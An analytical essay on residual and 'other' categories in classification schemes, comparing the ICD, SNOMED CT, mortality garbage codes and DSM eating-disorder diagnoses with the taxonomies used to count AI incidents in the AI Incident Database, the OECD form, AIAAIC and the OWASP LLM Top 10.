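A rarely used code may still be useful, and the ICD has such codes too. The Bennett Institute's usage data show that English hospitals recorded the ICD code for paratyphoid fever C only twice in the year to March 2024. Unused codes do little harm in themselves, but near-duplicates are harmful because they split cases of the same kind between them. The count for each code is then too low, and readers can't tell this from the count alone.

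### How the ICD has grown towards a nomenclature

ICD-10-CM has more than 70,000 codes, about five times as many as WHO's version. Much of the growth comes from giving combinations of details their own codes. A simple cut to the hand, for example, has nine codes. There are separate codes for the right hand, the left hand and an unspecified hand, each with three versions for active treatment, later care and lasting after-effects.

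More codes have not meant fewer residuals. Three of the nine codes are for an unspecified hand, and Ostropolets and colleagues mention a code for "unspecified juvenile rheumatoid arthritis of unspecified site". Although the ICD-10-CM has some of the bulk of a nomenclature, it still groups conditions together. 142,000 SNOMED CT concepts are mapped to it, an average of about two per code.

For the ICD-11, WHO instead built a large database, called the foundation, of diseases, injuries, symptoms and other entities. Each entity has a permanent identifier and can have several parents. WHO derives shorter lists from the foundation for particular uses, and the main list is for statistics on deaths and illness. Each entity has only one place in a derived list, so nothing is counted twice. The "other specified" and "unspecified" categories exist only in the derived lists, so WHO can change what an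 "other specified" category such as 1A03.Y covers without changing the meaning of any disease.

This answers much of Cimino's objection, but only if hospitals store the identifier as well as the statistical code. If they store only 1A03.Y, a researcher looking for enteroaggregative *E. coli* still can't distinguish those cases from the others under that code.

The ICD-11 also has extension codes, which add details such as severity, the side of the body or the infectious agent. Coders can use them only with a main code. Statisticians can therefore count only the main codes, while researchers can search for the details. With post-coordination, the cut hand needs one main code and a few reusable extensions instead of nine codes.

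WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) advertises more than 6.3 million searchable combinations. That figure counts what software can look up and is no evidence that coders can choose well among the combinations. SNOMED International, which has long experience with combined codes, warns in its *Practical Guide to Postcoordination* that they require careful implementation, skilled staff and specialised tools. In experiments with SNOMED CT, coders have often picked different codes for the same record. Extension codes are also easy to leave out, and busy coders probably will do so unless payment or a particular study depends on them.

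Even specialists with time to think can disagree about how to code vague entries. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* compares two forms for reporting cancer surgery. One had the option "other breast surgery" and the other had "not specified", and the researchers judged that doctors would choose them in the same situation. But the designers of one form had linked the option to the SNOMED CT code for "not recorded", and the designers of the other had linked it to "operation on breast". A search for breast operations would find the patients recorded under only one of these options. SNOMED CT has no residual category, but people still have to decide how to code "other" when it appears on a form.

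### A list of 66 harms

Some schemes for AI harms lean towards one code per concept. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that existing lists are too abstract and have too few types of harm. Its own list, HARM66+, has at least 66 types in eleven categories, from harm to animals to the loss of financial privacy. HARM66+ has no code for "other harm", although the companion list of victims has entries for other groups, other organisations and other life forms. Users can add more specific codes under the existing harm codes, down to individual incidents.

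HARM66+ has only 66 types, far fewer than SNOMED CT, but it is already detailed enough for one incident to fit several codes. The surgeon's video, which fitted none of the OECD's four harms well, is an example. "Personality theft" describes what happened to the surgeon. The harm to his supposed customers might come under fraud and scams, and the harm to the public under the manipulation of truth and knowledge. If somebody took Detoxil Water instead of seeing a doctor, "health and disease harm" would also apply. Fraud appears twice in the list, once among economic and corporate harms and once among financial harms to individuals.

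Khan and Prithula intend the types to be mutually exclusive. They tested each of the eleven categories by asking whether removing it would leave some harms that the others could not cover, and all eleven passed. The test shows that every category is needed, but it doesn't rule out overlap. "Bicycle" and "train" would pass the same test in the survey of commuters, although they overlap. In one of their own examples, automated decisions that deprive students of control over their education lead to three harm codes. Using several codes is reasonable for describing an incident, but to count incidents, the database would need a rule for choosing a primary code, like the dagger in the ICD-10.

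They also report that the list covers the harms in more than 1,500 incidents from the AIAAIC's collection. But one of the codes, "AI and automation harm", could apply to nearly any of them, which makes coverage easier to achieve. None of these tests shows whether two people would give the same incident the same code.

To work as a nomenclature, a list like this would need a definition for each code that separates it from its neighbours, such as a rule for telling the two kinds of fraud apart. It would also need a way to record a harm that nobody has named yet. SNOMED CT's coders can fall back on a general concept or combine existing ones, and its editors can add a concept within months. Coders could similarly fall back on HARM66+'s general codes for its eleven categories. But somebody would have to review proposals, merge duplicates and keep old codes usable year after year, and no AI incident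 database has an organisation like SNOMED International behind it.

The records would also need more detail. For example, until investigators explain why the self-driving bus in Toyooka hit the wall, a precise code for the cause would be a guess.

However, incident databases need fine codes less than hospitals do. Nobody can split a coarse code later if returning to the original records is impractical, as it is for a health service with billions of entries. But the AI Incident Database is small and keeps the published reports behind its incidents. At ten minutes each, one person could recode all 1,828 incidents in about 305 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. The editors could therefore start with broad categories and divide them when somebody has a question that requires finer ones, as long as the reports contain the answer.

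## The case for several taxonomies over one set of records

Because the AIID keeps the reports behind each incident, its editors don't have to settle on a single list of categories. When the database published its first set of labels, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AIID does not offer "one canonical source of truth", because reasonable parties can have good reasons to classify an incident differently. The database therefore collects several reports about the same event and hosts several taxonomies, which outside groups can design for their own purposes.

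In October 2020, a football club in Scotland filmed a match with an AI camera that was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a referee's bald head. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) points out that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Both sides agree on the facts, so more reporting would not settle the disagreement.

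Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish the reports, which are the evidence, from the numbered incident, which is the editors' short account of an event. Taxonomies add a third layer, and the groups that contribute them are responsible for them, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. A poor label therefore doesn't alter the reports, and readers can check the label against them. But every taxonomy depends on the editors' decisions about where one incident ends and the next begins. For example, if the editors record a campaign of fake adverts as one incident and also give some of the adverts their own numbers, a count under any of the taxonomies will include those adverts twice.

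### The taxonomies that the AIID hosts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed the first taxonomy and later replaced it with a second edition, mainly about harm. Hoffmann and Frase, who worked on it, divide harms into tangible ones, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible ones, such as psychological distress. They separate the two because people agree much more easily on whether a tangible harm occurred. Their general framework has an "other" category under both headings because new types of harm keep emerging.

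In the second edition for the AIID, CSET's coders recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they are fairly common in the database, interest policymakers and are relatively easy to judge. They left out others, including psychological harm and violations of privacy. The coders recorded whether one of the "special interest" harms had occurred. A "no" could mean that an incident caused no intangible harm or that it caused an unlisted kind, so the "no" answers in effect include a residual category that nobody can count.

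CSET handled missing information more carefully. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* has separate answers, "other" and "unclear", for the economic sector in which an incident occurred, and these correspond to the ICD's "other specified" and "unspecified". Under the field definitions in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, coders who cannot determine the level of tangible harm should also explain why in a note. The first edition, *CSETv0*, had already separated the two residual categories in places. For the type of machine involved, it has "unknown/unclear" as well as "other" followed by a few words, such as "medical system".

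Many of CSET's questions can be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and coders used "maybe" for two kinds of doubt. Sometimes the reports lacked information, such as whether a company had sold the system to users. In other cases, coders could not decide whether a system was AI or ordinary software that follows fixed rules. A more detailed report would resolve the first kind of doubt, but the second may require a better definition of AI.

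The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is about the causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for news reports, which rarely contain much technical detail (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Coders first label the system's goal, such as face recognition, which is nearly always clear from the reports. They then infer what technology the system used, drawing on their own expertise and on earlier incidents with the same goal. Finally, they infer the technical failure in the same way.

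Each label is either "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. Coders attach the passages that support the label and can add comments. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". The coders gave each incident an average of 3.78 causes, so a table of causes would add up to about 155 rather than 41.

GMF does not need an "other" category because coders who find a new kind of failure can create a tag for it. It is the closest of the hosted taxonomies to a nomenclature, and it runs the same risk of near-duplicates. Where the ICD would have "unspecified", GMF's coders can record an educated guess as a "potential" cause. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists distributional bias, roughly a skew in the data, as a known cause of 39 incidents and a potential cause of 25. The number of incidents with this cause is therefore between 39 and 64,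 if the coders' "known" labels are right and they overlooked no cases.

If coders attribute the first few crashes of self-driving vehicles to "generalization failure" (trouble with conditions unlike those in training), later coders who look up those incidents will be more likely to use the same label for the bus in Toyooka. Ten such labels may then be much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations. The attached passages help readers discount labels that rest on little more than precedent.

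The third contribution comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from many documents, and consists of two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a harm, when, and whether anyone intended it. Each of these questions has two named answers and "Other". The definitions in the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page show that all three "Other" labels mix the ICD's two residuals:

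| Question | Named answers | "Other" as "other specified" | "Other" as "unspecified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was the cause? | AI, human | Neither | Ambiguous |
| When did the risk arise? | Before deployment, after deployment | Both | No clear time |
| Was it intentional? | Intentional, unintentional | Both | Not clearly stated |

"Both" makes more sense for risks than for incidents. The energy use of AI models, one of MIT's examples, is a problem before and after deployment, but a crash happens at a particular time. So the "unspecified" half of "Other" may matter more when coders apply the taxonomy to incidents. Splitting each "Other" in two would add only three labels.

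MIT's domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and then into subdomains. The AIID's copy has 23 subdomains, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24 in a more recent version. None is called "other", so a coder who finds an unlisted kind of harm has to choose the nearest subdomain or leave the field empty. Many subdomains are broad, though. The one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes impersonating a trusted person for money, which fits the Slovenian surgeon's video well.

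### The OECD's form and AIAAIC's list of harms

The OECD has designed a form for reporting incidents that it hopes governments will share. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 add details. Seven of the 29 are compulsory, including the type of harm and a description of the incident in the submitter's own words.

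The OECD's form names seven types of harm: physical; psychological; reputational; economic or property; environmental; harm to the public interest or critical infrastructure; and harm to human or fundamental rights. Submitters can tick more than one, and the form has an eighth option, "other (specify)". The OECD's definition of an incident has no "other". The surgeon could tick "reputational", but his case would still have to meet that definition.

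Thirteen of the 29 questions offer "other (specify)" as an answer, but none offers "unknown". This matters little for optional questions, which a submitter can leave blank. But the question about the AI system's role is compulsory, and its named answers include direct cause, contributing factor and human error. Someone reporting the Toyooka crash before the investigation ends could hardly choose any of them and would probably tick "other" and write "unknown". The "other" category would then mix cases that the ICD puts in two separate residual categories, though an editor could separate them later by reading what people wrote.

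A group of volunteers developed AIAAIC's taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists its 69 specific harms under nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Coders choose from menus and can submit comments. They may list as many harms as they find, and the specific harms can overlap. For instance, an incident that makes many people ill could involve both "personal health deterioration", a physical harm, and "damage to public health", a societal one.

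None of the nine types is "other". Abercrombie and colleagues expect to add harms as new ones appear, mostly at the more specific level. They argue that although stability is desirable in a taxonomy of plants and animals, new technology requires flexibility. This is a reasonable argument for revising the list often, but coders still need a way to record new harms between revisions. An "other" category with a required description would give them one, and would give the group candidates for the next revision.

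Coders also mark each harm as "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, or "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. In GMF, "potential" instead describes a cause that probably did contribute to an incident, so adding up the "potential" labels from the two schemes would be meaningless.

### Coding two incidents under every scheme

The surgeon's video and the Toyooka bus show what the AIID gains from having several taxonomies. A coder would probably label them as follows:

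| Scheme | The surgeon's video | The unknown cause of the bus crash |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Detrimental content | "Maybe" for the link between the AI and the crash |
| GMF | Misinformation generation hazard | A "potential" failure, or no label |
| MIT, causal | Human, intentional, after deployment | "Other" |
| MIT, domain | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Perhaps lack of capability or robustness |
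| OECD form | Reputational harm | "Other", with "unknown" as the description |
| AIAAIC | Impersonation, loss of personality rights, defamation | No question about causes |

The video fitted poorly under the four harms in the OECD's definition, but it has a suitable place in every row. The labels also complement each other. CSET's label describes the video but not what the surgeon lost. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine types of harm with CSET's scheme and found that it had no equivalent for autonomy, psychological harm or reputational harm. MIT's causal taxonomy shows that somebody made the video on purpose, which AIAAIC's labels do not.

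Combining taxonomies also gives more detail with few labels. MIT's causal taxonomy has nine labels, in three groups of three, and the AIID's copy of the domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains. Together they allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 23 = 621 combinations, though MIT has to maintain only 32 labels. This works because the two taxonomies cover different aspects of an incident. SNOMED CT gets the same advantage from post-coordination.

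A second scheme can also help editors see what is in the first one's residual category. Suppose 20% of 1,000 incidents fall in the residual of a taxonomy of harms, and 15% fall in the residual of a taxonomy of causes. If the two residuals are unrelated, 20% × 15% = 3% of the incidents, or 30, will be in both. The other 170 incidents with an unclassified harm will have a named cause. If 80 of them involve cloned voices, the editors have a good candidate for a new category of harm.

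But the two residuals are probably related. The overlap could be as large as 15%, in which case only 50 of the 200 unclassified harms would have a named cause. A short news item that leaves out what happened to the victim probably leaves out the technical cause too, so it will be "unspecified" under both taxonomies. The bus incident, for example, has some place in each of the first five schemes in the table, but none of them explains why the bus hit the wall. Using several taxonomies therefore works well for "other specified" cases but poorly for "unspecified" ones.

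### Incomplete labels and incompatible totals

Researchers can compare two taxonomies only on incidents labelled under both, and people rarely keep up the labelling. According to McGregor, CSET's first edition covered every incident in the AIID at its launch in July 2021. The second edition never caught up with the growing database. CSET developed and applied it over two years from June 2022, then stopped after labelling nearly 300 incidents, about a sixth of the AIID's present total. Those incidents can't show how harms have changed since June 2024, and they are a reliable guide to earlier years only if they resemble the incidents CSET left out.

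Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database. This is true of hand-assigned labels, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* uses a language model's labels for every incident.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) sets out seven principles for accepting new taxonomies. It favours contributors who will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents. Under the policy, a new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, and its categories should be "not so granular as to be unwieldy" but numerous enough to be useful. The other principles concern expertise, neutrality, licensing and technical formats.

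None of the seven principles requires categories to be mutually exclusive or to cover every case, and none mentions "other" or "unspecified", so a taxonomy could meet them all and still be unsuitable for counting. It is unclear whether the editors apply the policy. The policy appears on a staging copy of the website, where developers test changes, but the live site's menus do not link to it. The only requirement given in the live list of taxonomies is "sufficient quality and completeness".

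Even complete labels would not make the totals comparable. CSET counts an event as AI harm only if a person, place or thing suffered harm, or could have, and the harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Its charts therefore show two totals for each sector. CSET labelled 15 incidents in education, but only six met its definition of AI harm. In law enforcement, 14 of 16 did. The two sectors have nearly the same number of labelled incidents, but law enforcement has more than twice as many that meet the definition.

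Sidhu and colleagues reply that taxonomies need not agree, because people use them to answer different questions. Governments do have to reconcile their definitions of an incident, since these determine what companies must report. But the same records can be classified under both a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms. For example, a crash can be a failure of robustness in the first and property damage in the second.

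This reply is convincing when one taxonomy classifies causes and another classifies harms, but CSET, the OECD and AIAAIC all classify harms. The OECD's form and AIAAIC's list both have a heading for psychological harm, which would cover a chatbot making a user severely depressed. CSET's first edition had one too, but its second does not. A reader who relied on the second edition might conclude that AI systems rarely cause psychological harm, even though the coders had no label for it.

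Hoffmann and Frase anticipated this problem and suggested that organisations start from a common framework, adapt it to their needs and document every change, so that others can work out which categories correspond. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is already something like this. Ten of its 13 categories of harm are based on CSET's, and the other three, including psychological harm, are additions. Figures for the ten may be roughly comparable with CSET's if the definitions have stayed the same.

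The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a more thorough remedy, in which a language model helps reclassify old datasets under one consistent scheme. The totals would then be comparable, but someone would first have to choose a single list for counting, as supporters of an ICD-style classification recommend.

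## Whether residual categories reveal new problems or hide them

Supporters of the ICD's arrangement expect that when "other specified" fills up, the editors will read the cases and find a category or two worth adding. Critics such as Cimino would expect new problems to get lost there, because nobody can usefully search for a code that has no meaning of its own. Both outcomes have a long history in medicine, and AI incident databases have begun to provide some evidence too.

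### Deaths with no usable cause

Mortality statistics count each death once, under its underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Farr complained in 1840 about vague causes such as "old age" and "visitation of God". Doctors still write causes that statisticians can't use, and in 1996 Murray and Lopez gave the practice its present name, "garbage coding". They were working on the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much death and ill health each disease causes around the world.

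*Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (Naghavi, Makela et al., 2010) distinguishes four types of garbage code. The first type covers conditions that result from an earlier injury or disease, such as paraplegia. The second covers intermediate steps on the way to death, such as heart failure, and the third covers final steps, such as cardiac arrest. The fourth covers unspecified causes within a known group, such as a cancer with no stated site.

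Garbage codes therefore overlap with residual categories but are not identical to them. "Heart failure" is a clear diagnosis with its own code, and it counts as garbage only because it doesn't identify what damaged the heart. An "other specified" code, by contrast, need not be garbage. *Trends and patterns of disparities in diabetes and chronic kidney disease mortality* uses the GBD's list of causes, which includes "chronic kidney disease due to other causes" for cases not due to diabetes, high blood pressure or inflammation of the kidney's filters. Researchers leave deaths in that category while they move deaths out of garbage codes. In *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar*, they even move some poorly described heart deaths into a residual category, "other cardiovascular and circulatory diseases".

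Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Public health utility of cause of death data*, rank garbage codes by how much they leave open:

| Class | Example | Possible underlying causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sepsis | Almost anything, including infections, chronic diseases and injuries |
| 2 | Unspecified accidental injury | Any kind of injury |
| 3 | Cancer with an ill-defined site | Any cancer |
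| 4 | Unspecified stroke | One of three types of stroke |

Class 4 codes may do little harm. *Improving the quality of cause of death data for public health policy* (Naghavi, Richards and colleagues, 2020) argues that health officials can act on "unspecified pneumonia", although the GBD treats it as garbage. Whether a code is garbage depends partly on the question the data are used to answer.

Garbage codes are very common in some countries. *Are cause of death data fit for purpose?* (Iburg, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 countries and found that the share of deaths with such codes ranged from 7% in Finland to 66% in Egypt. A country's level of development explains only part of the difference, since the share was 36% in Japan and 18% in Kyrgyzstan.

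More detailed lists have not solved the problem. In the 2010 study, Naghavi and colleagues found that garbage codes fell from more than 43% of deaths under the ICD-7 to 24% under the ICD-10. But the older data came in condensed tables that merged many causes, which inflated the fourth type. The other three types stayed between 10% and 18% of deaths for about 50 years.

### What redistribution can recover

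The GBD's researchers reassign garbage-coded deaths to likely underlying causes, which they call redistribution. Their preferred method uses death certificates on which a doctor recorded the whole chain of events. Suppose sepsis was involved in 20% of 2,000 deaths from pneumonia (400 deaths) and 2% of 5,000 deaths from diabetes (100 deaths). If these were the only two causes, the researchers would assign 80% of the deaths recorded only as "sepsis" to pneumonia and 20% to diabetes. In practice they use many causes and separate figures for each age group, sex, place and year.

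This method can't help with unspecified strokes, because no doctor writes both "stroke" and "ischaemic stroke" (the kind due to a blocked artery) on one certificate. The researchers instead use differences in coding quality. As doctors write "unspecified stroke" less often, they name particular types more often, so the researchers can use a statistical model to infer which types had been recorded as unspecified. For a few conditions such as anaemia, which accounts for very few deaths, they rely on what causes the condition in living patients.

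The simplest method is used for about 40% of garbage-coded deaths. It divides them among the known causes in proportion to the deaths already assigned to each. Johnson and colleagues concede that this rests on a strong assumption, that doctors are equally likely to miscode every cause. The same assumption would probably produce too high a count of enterohaemorrhagic cases among the *E. coli* patients.

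Redistribution can greatly change what a country's main health problems appear to be. In Brazil in 2015, ischaemic stroke rose from the 31st most common cause of death to the second. In the United States it rose from 28th to fifth, and opioid use disorders rose from 141st to 16th. In France, deaths from falls rose from 7,590 to 18,247. These comparisons also include corrections for misdiagnosis, mainly of dementia, Parkinson's disease and a heart rhythm disorder, but most of the change in strokes probably comes from deaths whose certificates didn't give the type of stroke.

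The corrected figures depend heavily on the model. According to *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data*, an earlier model attributed all heart failure deaths among men over 50 in developed countries to ischaemic heart disease, while a newer one reassigned only 25%. A health ministry could reasonably draw different conclusions from the two models.

Redistribution also works only for known causes. The researchers choose the possible causes from an existing list, so they can recover hidden strokes but not a disease that nobody has named.

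A low garbage share can be misleading too. Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Nicaragua and Colombia had much lower shares than expected for their level of development. Iburg and colleagues think it quite possible that these countries have introduced procedures to avoid garbage codes. Such procedures would lower the share whether they made doctors investigate more carefully, which would improve the data, or made them write "heart attack" where they would once have written "unknown", which would make the data worse. Somebody would have to compare the certificates with the patients' medical records to tell which had happened.

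### Eating disorders that fitted neither diagnosis

The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, the DSM-IV, fully defined only two of the main eating disorders. People with anorexia nervosa are severely underweight, and people with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the effects, for example by vomiting. Most other patients with a serious eating disorder received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified".

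Eating disorder not otherwise specified (EDNOS) was meant to be a residual category. *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)* (Fairburn and Bohn, 2005) pointed out that it was the most common eating disorder diagnosis in routine practice and that nobody had researched how to treat it. *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS* (Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) then reported on 170 consecutive patients assessed with standard interviews and questionnaires, of whom 102 (60%) received the residual diagnosis. These patients were about as ill as those with bulimia, had been ill for about as long and had similar symptoms. Adjusting the criteria for the named disorders moved few patients out of the residual category.

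So the residual share clearly showed that two diagnoses were not enough, but researchers had to examine the patients to learn what was missing. The label also seems to have discouraged them from doing so, since few people choose to specialise in a category called "not otherwise specified". Fairburn and Bohn suggested a new diagnosis, "mixed eating disorder", which would at least have given these patients a named diagnosis.

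As *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses* describes, the next edition, the DSM-5, instead lowered the thresholds for anorexia and bulimia and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. It also split the residual category into "other specified" and "unspecified", as the ICD does, and listed examples under the first, such as purging disorder.

*A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis* applied DSM-5 and the previous edition to 285 patients at a specialist service in Victoria, Australia. Under DSM-5, the residual category shrank from 99 patients (35%) to 32 (11%), while anorexia gained 65 patients and bulimia gained two. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from a wider definition of anorexia, which raised the number of anorexia patients by half although no one's health had changed.

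The revision did less to shrink the residual category among patients with obesity. In *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns*, 27 of 29 cases fell in that category under the old criteria and 21 of 32 under the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven of the 21 matched none of the listed examples. One of these seven met the criteria for binge eating disorder except that the binges lasted four hours instead of two.

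An "other specified" category will always hold some cases of recognised problems that narrowly missed a cut-off, along with any that are new, and a combined count doesn't show the proportion of each. Widening a neighbouring category is a good way to handle the near misses if the patients need the same treatment, but it makes new kinds of problem even harder to notice because it puts them in a larger category.

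### AIDS before it had a code

In June 1981, doctors reported that five young men in Los Angeles had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that rarely affects people with healthy immune systems. These were the first published cases of what became known as AIDS. The ninth revision of the ICD, then in use, had no code for AIDS.

According to CDC, the US public health agency, American coders classified many AIDS deaths before 1987 under deficiency of cell-mediated immunity, a category they adapted for AIDS from 1983 to 1986. They classified others under *Pneumocystis* pneumonia or other conditions. For hospital patients in 1984 and 1985, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) identified AIDS by the code 279.19, the "other" subdivision of the same immune deficiency category.

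Some AIDS deaths were therefore coded to a residual category and others to named diseases. Someone who watched only the "other" codes would have missed the patients whose death certificates gave pneumonia as the cause. Nor could anyone tell from the code for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia alone whether a patient had AIDS.

New codes came several years later. The first set of hospital codes took effect in October 1986, and NCHS's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Infection Codes* later replaced it. NCHS introduced codes 042 to 044 for deaths, starting with the 1987 data. NCHS's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Mortality* marks them with an asterisk because they were not part of the original ICD-9.

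Officials could follow the epidemic because they did not depend on the ICD alone. A separate surveillance system collected reports of AIDS cases. It recorded a 32% increase in deaths from 1986 to 1987, though CDC cautioned that a changed case definition might explain part of the increase.

The alarm in 1981 came from doctors who noticed a very rare disease in patients who did not normally get it. Five cases are strong evidence of a change when the expected number is close to zero, although small counts are usually poor evidence of a trend. This supports using fine codes, because the same cases would probably have gone unnoticed in a large category for "other infections". However, the doctors also knew the patients' ages and medical histories, which no disease code contains.

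### How often AI incidents land in a residual

The taxonomies in the AI Incident Database (AIID) differ widely in how many incidents appear hard to classify. The AIID's page on the MIT taxonomies has counts for 988 incidents, and its page on the first edition of CSET's taxonomy covers 100 early ones. The sector counts for CSET's second edition come from the charts on the AIID's website.

| Question | Scheme | Residual labels | Residual share |
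|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was the cause? | MIT | 8 of 988 | 0.8% |
| When did the risk arise? | MIT | 8 of 988 | 0.8% |
| Was it intentional? | MIT | 12 of 988 | 1.2% |
| Was it intentional? | CSET, first edition | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| Did harm occur, or was it a near miss? | CSET, first edition | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| In which sector did it happen? | CSET, second edition | 4 of 268 | 1.5% |

The two figures for intent differ by a factor of 20, though both schemes classify incidents from the same database by roughly the same criterion. Part of the gap probably reflects real differences between the incidents, since MIT's labels cover more recent ones, including many scams, which are clearly intentional. But if we exclude every incident labelled intentional or deliberate, the residual category still holds only 12 of 572 incidents (2%) under MIT's scheme, compared with 24 of 96 (25%) under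 CSET's.

The difference in coders may explain much of the rest. CSET told its human coders to choose "unclear" when the evidence was contradictory or too thin. A language model assigned MIT's labels, and it may have picked a definite label where a person would have chosen "unclear". The easiest check would be to look up the MIT labels for the 24 incidents that CSET's coders found unclear. If nearly all of them were labelled "unintentional", MIT's small residual would be the result of labels chosen without enough evidence, unless later reports had made the intent clear.

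CSET's coders recorded harm in 41 of 100 incidents and a near miss in 15, and marked the other 44 "unclear". The "unclear" label is informative because it shows how uncertain the count of harmful incidents is. If the definite labels are right, the true number is between 41 and 85. Forcing coders to choose between "harm" and "near miss" would have produced a much more precise number with no better evidence.

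The same coders found the severity of harm unclear in only 16 incidents. This is probably partly because every level of severity above "negligible" covers both harm that happened and harm that nearly happened, so a coder could often rate an incident without deciding which it was. No incident was unclear on whether anybody had died, because coders were to answer "false" if there was no evidence of a death, so they recorded missing information as "false". That default is sensible for deaths, which journalists rarely leave out, but it would be a bad one for psychological harm, which they often leave out.

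### The largest category in MIT's taxonomy

MIT's domain taxonomy has no residual category, so every incident that gets a label counts as successfully classified. The largest subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", holds 253 of the 988 incidents (26%). It covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", which describes nearly any malfunction.

The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", like heart failure on a death certificate, describes something real without explaining what went wrong. The incident with the self-driving bus in Toyooka could go there now, while the cause is unknown, and stay there after the investigation, whether the fault lay in the sensors, the software or the maps. An incident with a new kind of failure could go there too, and the counts would not show that the failure was new.

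None of this proves that the subdomain contains incidents that fit no subdomain. AI systems do often fail because they are unreliable, and 253 may be about the right number. To find out, researchers could draw 100 of these incidents at random, mix them with 100 from the subdomain for fraud and scams, and remove the labels. Two people would then classify each incident independently, with "other specified" and "unspecified" as extra options. The fraud cases provide a baseline, because people who have an "other" option will occasionally use it for any kind of incident.

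Suppose the coders put 30 of the 100 capability incidents in one of the two residual categories, but only five of the fraud incidents. With a margin of error of about seven percentage points, roughly 58 to 94 of all 253 capability incidents would belong in those categories. If most of the 30 were "unspecified", the editors would need better reports, but if most were "other specified", reading them should suggest new categories.

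### A third of the records outside the list

The best direct evidence of forced coding comes from computer security. OWASP, an organisation of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help to lead the project, compared the experts' ranking with 6,639 incidents. Three language models read each incident and assigned it to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it "out of scope".

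By consensus, the models classified 2,394 incidents, or 36%, as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real harms that do not involve a weakness in a language model. Examples include facial recognition that misidentifies people, biased hiring tools and recommendation systems that radicalise users. They consider "out of scope" a correct answer for such cases, and it is correct for their purpose.

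Their examples can't be typical of the 2,394 out-of-scope incidents, though. Only 342 of the full set of 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, which collects harms of this kind. The others came from three databases of software vulnerabilities. Even if every AIAAIC incident was out of scope, at least 2,052 of the 2,394, or about six in seven, came from the vulnerability databases. Many of these are probably ordinary flaws in machine learning software, because Lambros and Wilson collected anything that matched AI-related keywords.

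One of the candidate risks, "weaponized LLM abuse", covered the use of AI as a weapon. With 863 incidents, it came eighth of the 20 in the ranking by incidents but 17th in the experts' ranking, and OWASP left it off the published ten. Lambros and Wilson attribute the large count to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. They suggest that the experts ranked it low because most of these incidents involve no flaw that a developer could fix. This is a fair reason to leave it off a list of software risks, but an incident database that adopted the list would have no good place for the surgeon's video.

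The broad definition may not be the whole explanation either. At least 521 of the 863 incidents must have come from the vulnerability databases, which contain few deepfakes. Some of these incidents may not have fit any category well, but the classifier had to assign them to one.

To test the classifier behind the incident ranking, one of the researchers classified 1,200 incidents by hand and found that about 38% belonged to none of the 20 risks. The classifier never used "out of scope", so it assigned a specific risk to every one of these incidents. It put too many incidents in a few categories, including misinformation and the disclosure of sensitive information. A reader who saw only that its residual share was zero could conclude that the 20 risks covered every incident.

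Ranking the risks by the classifier's counts still gave an order close to the one from the hand-made labels, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Forced coding can leave a ranking nearly intact while making the individual counts too high. But it prevents the search for new problems, because nobody would have known that 38% of the incidents needed a closer look.

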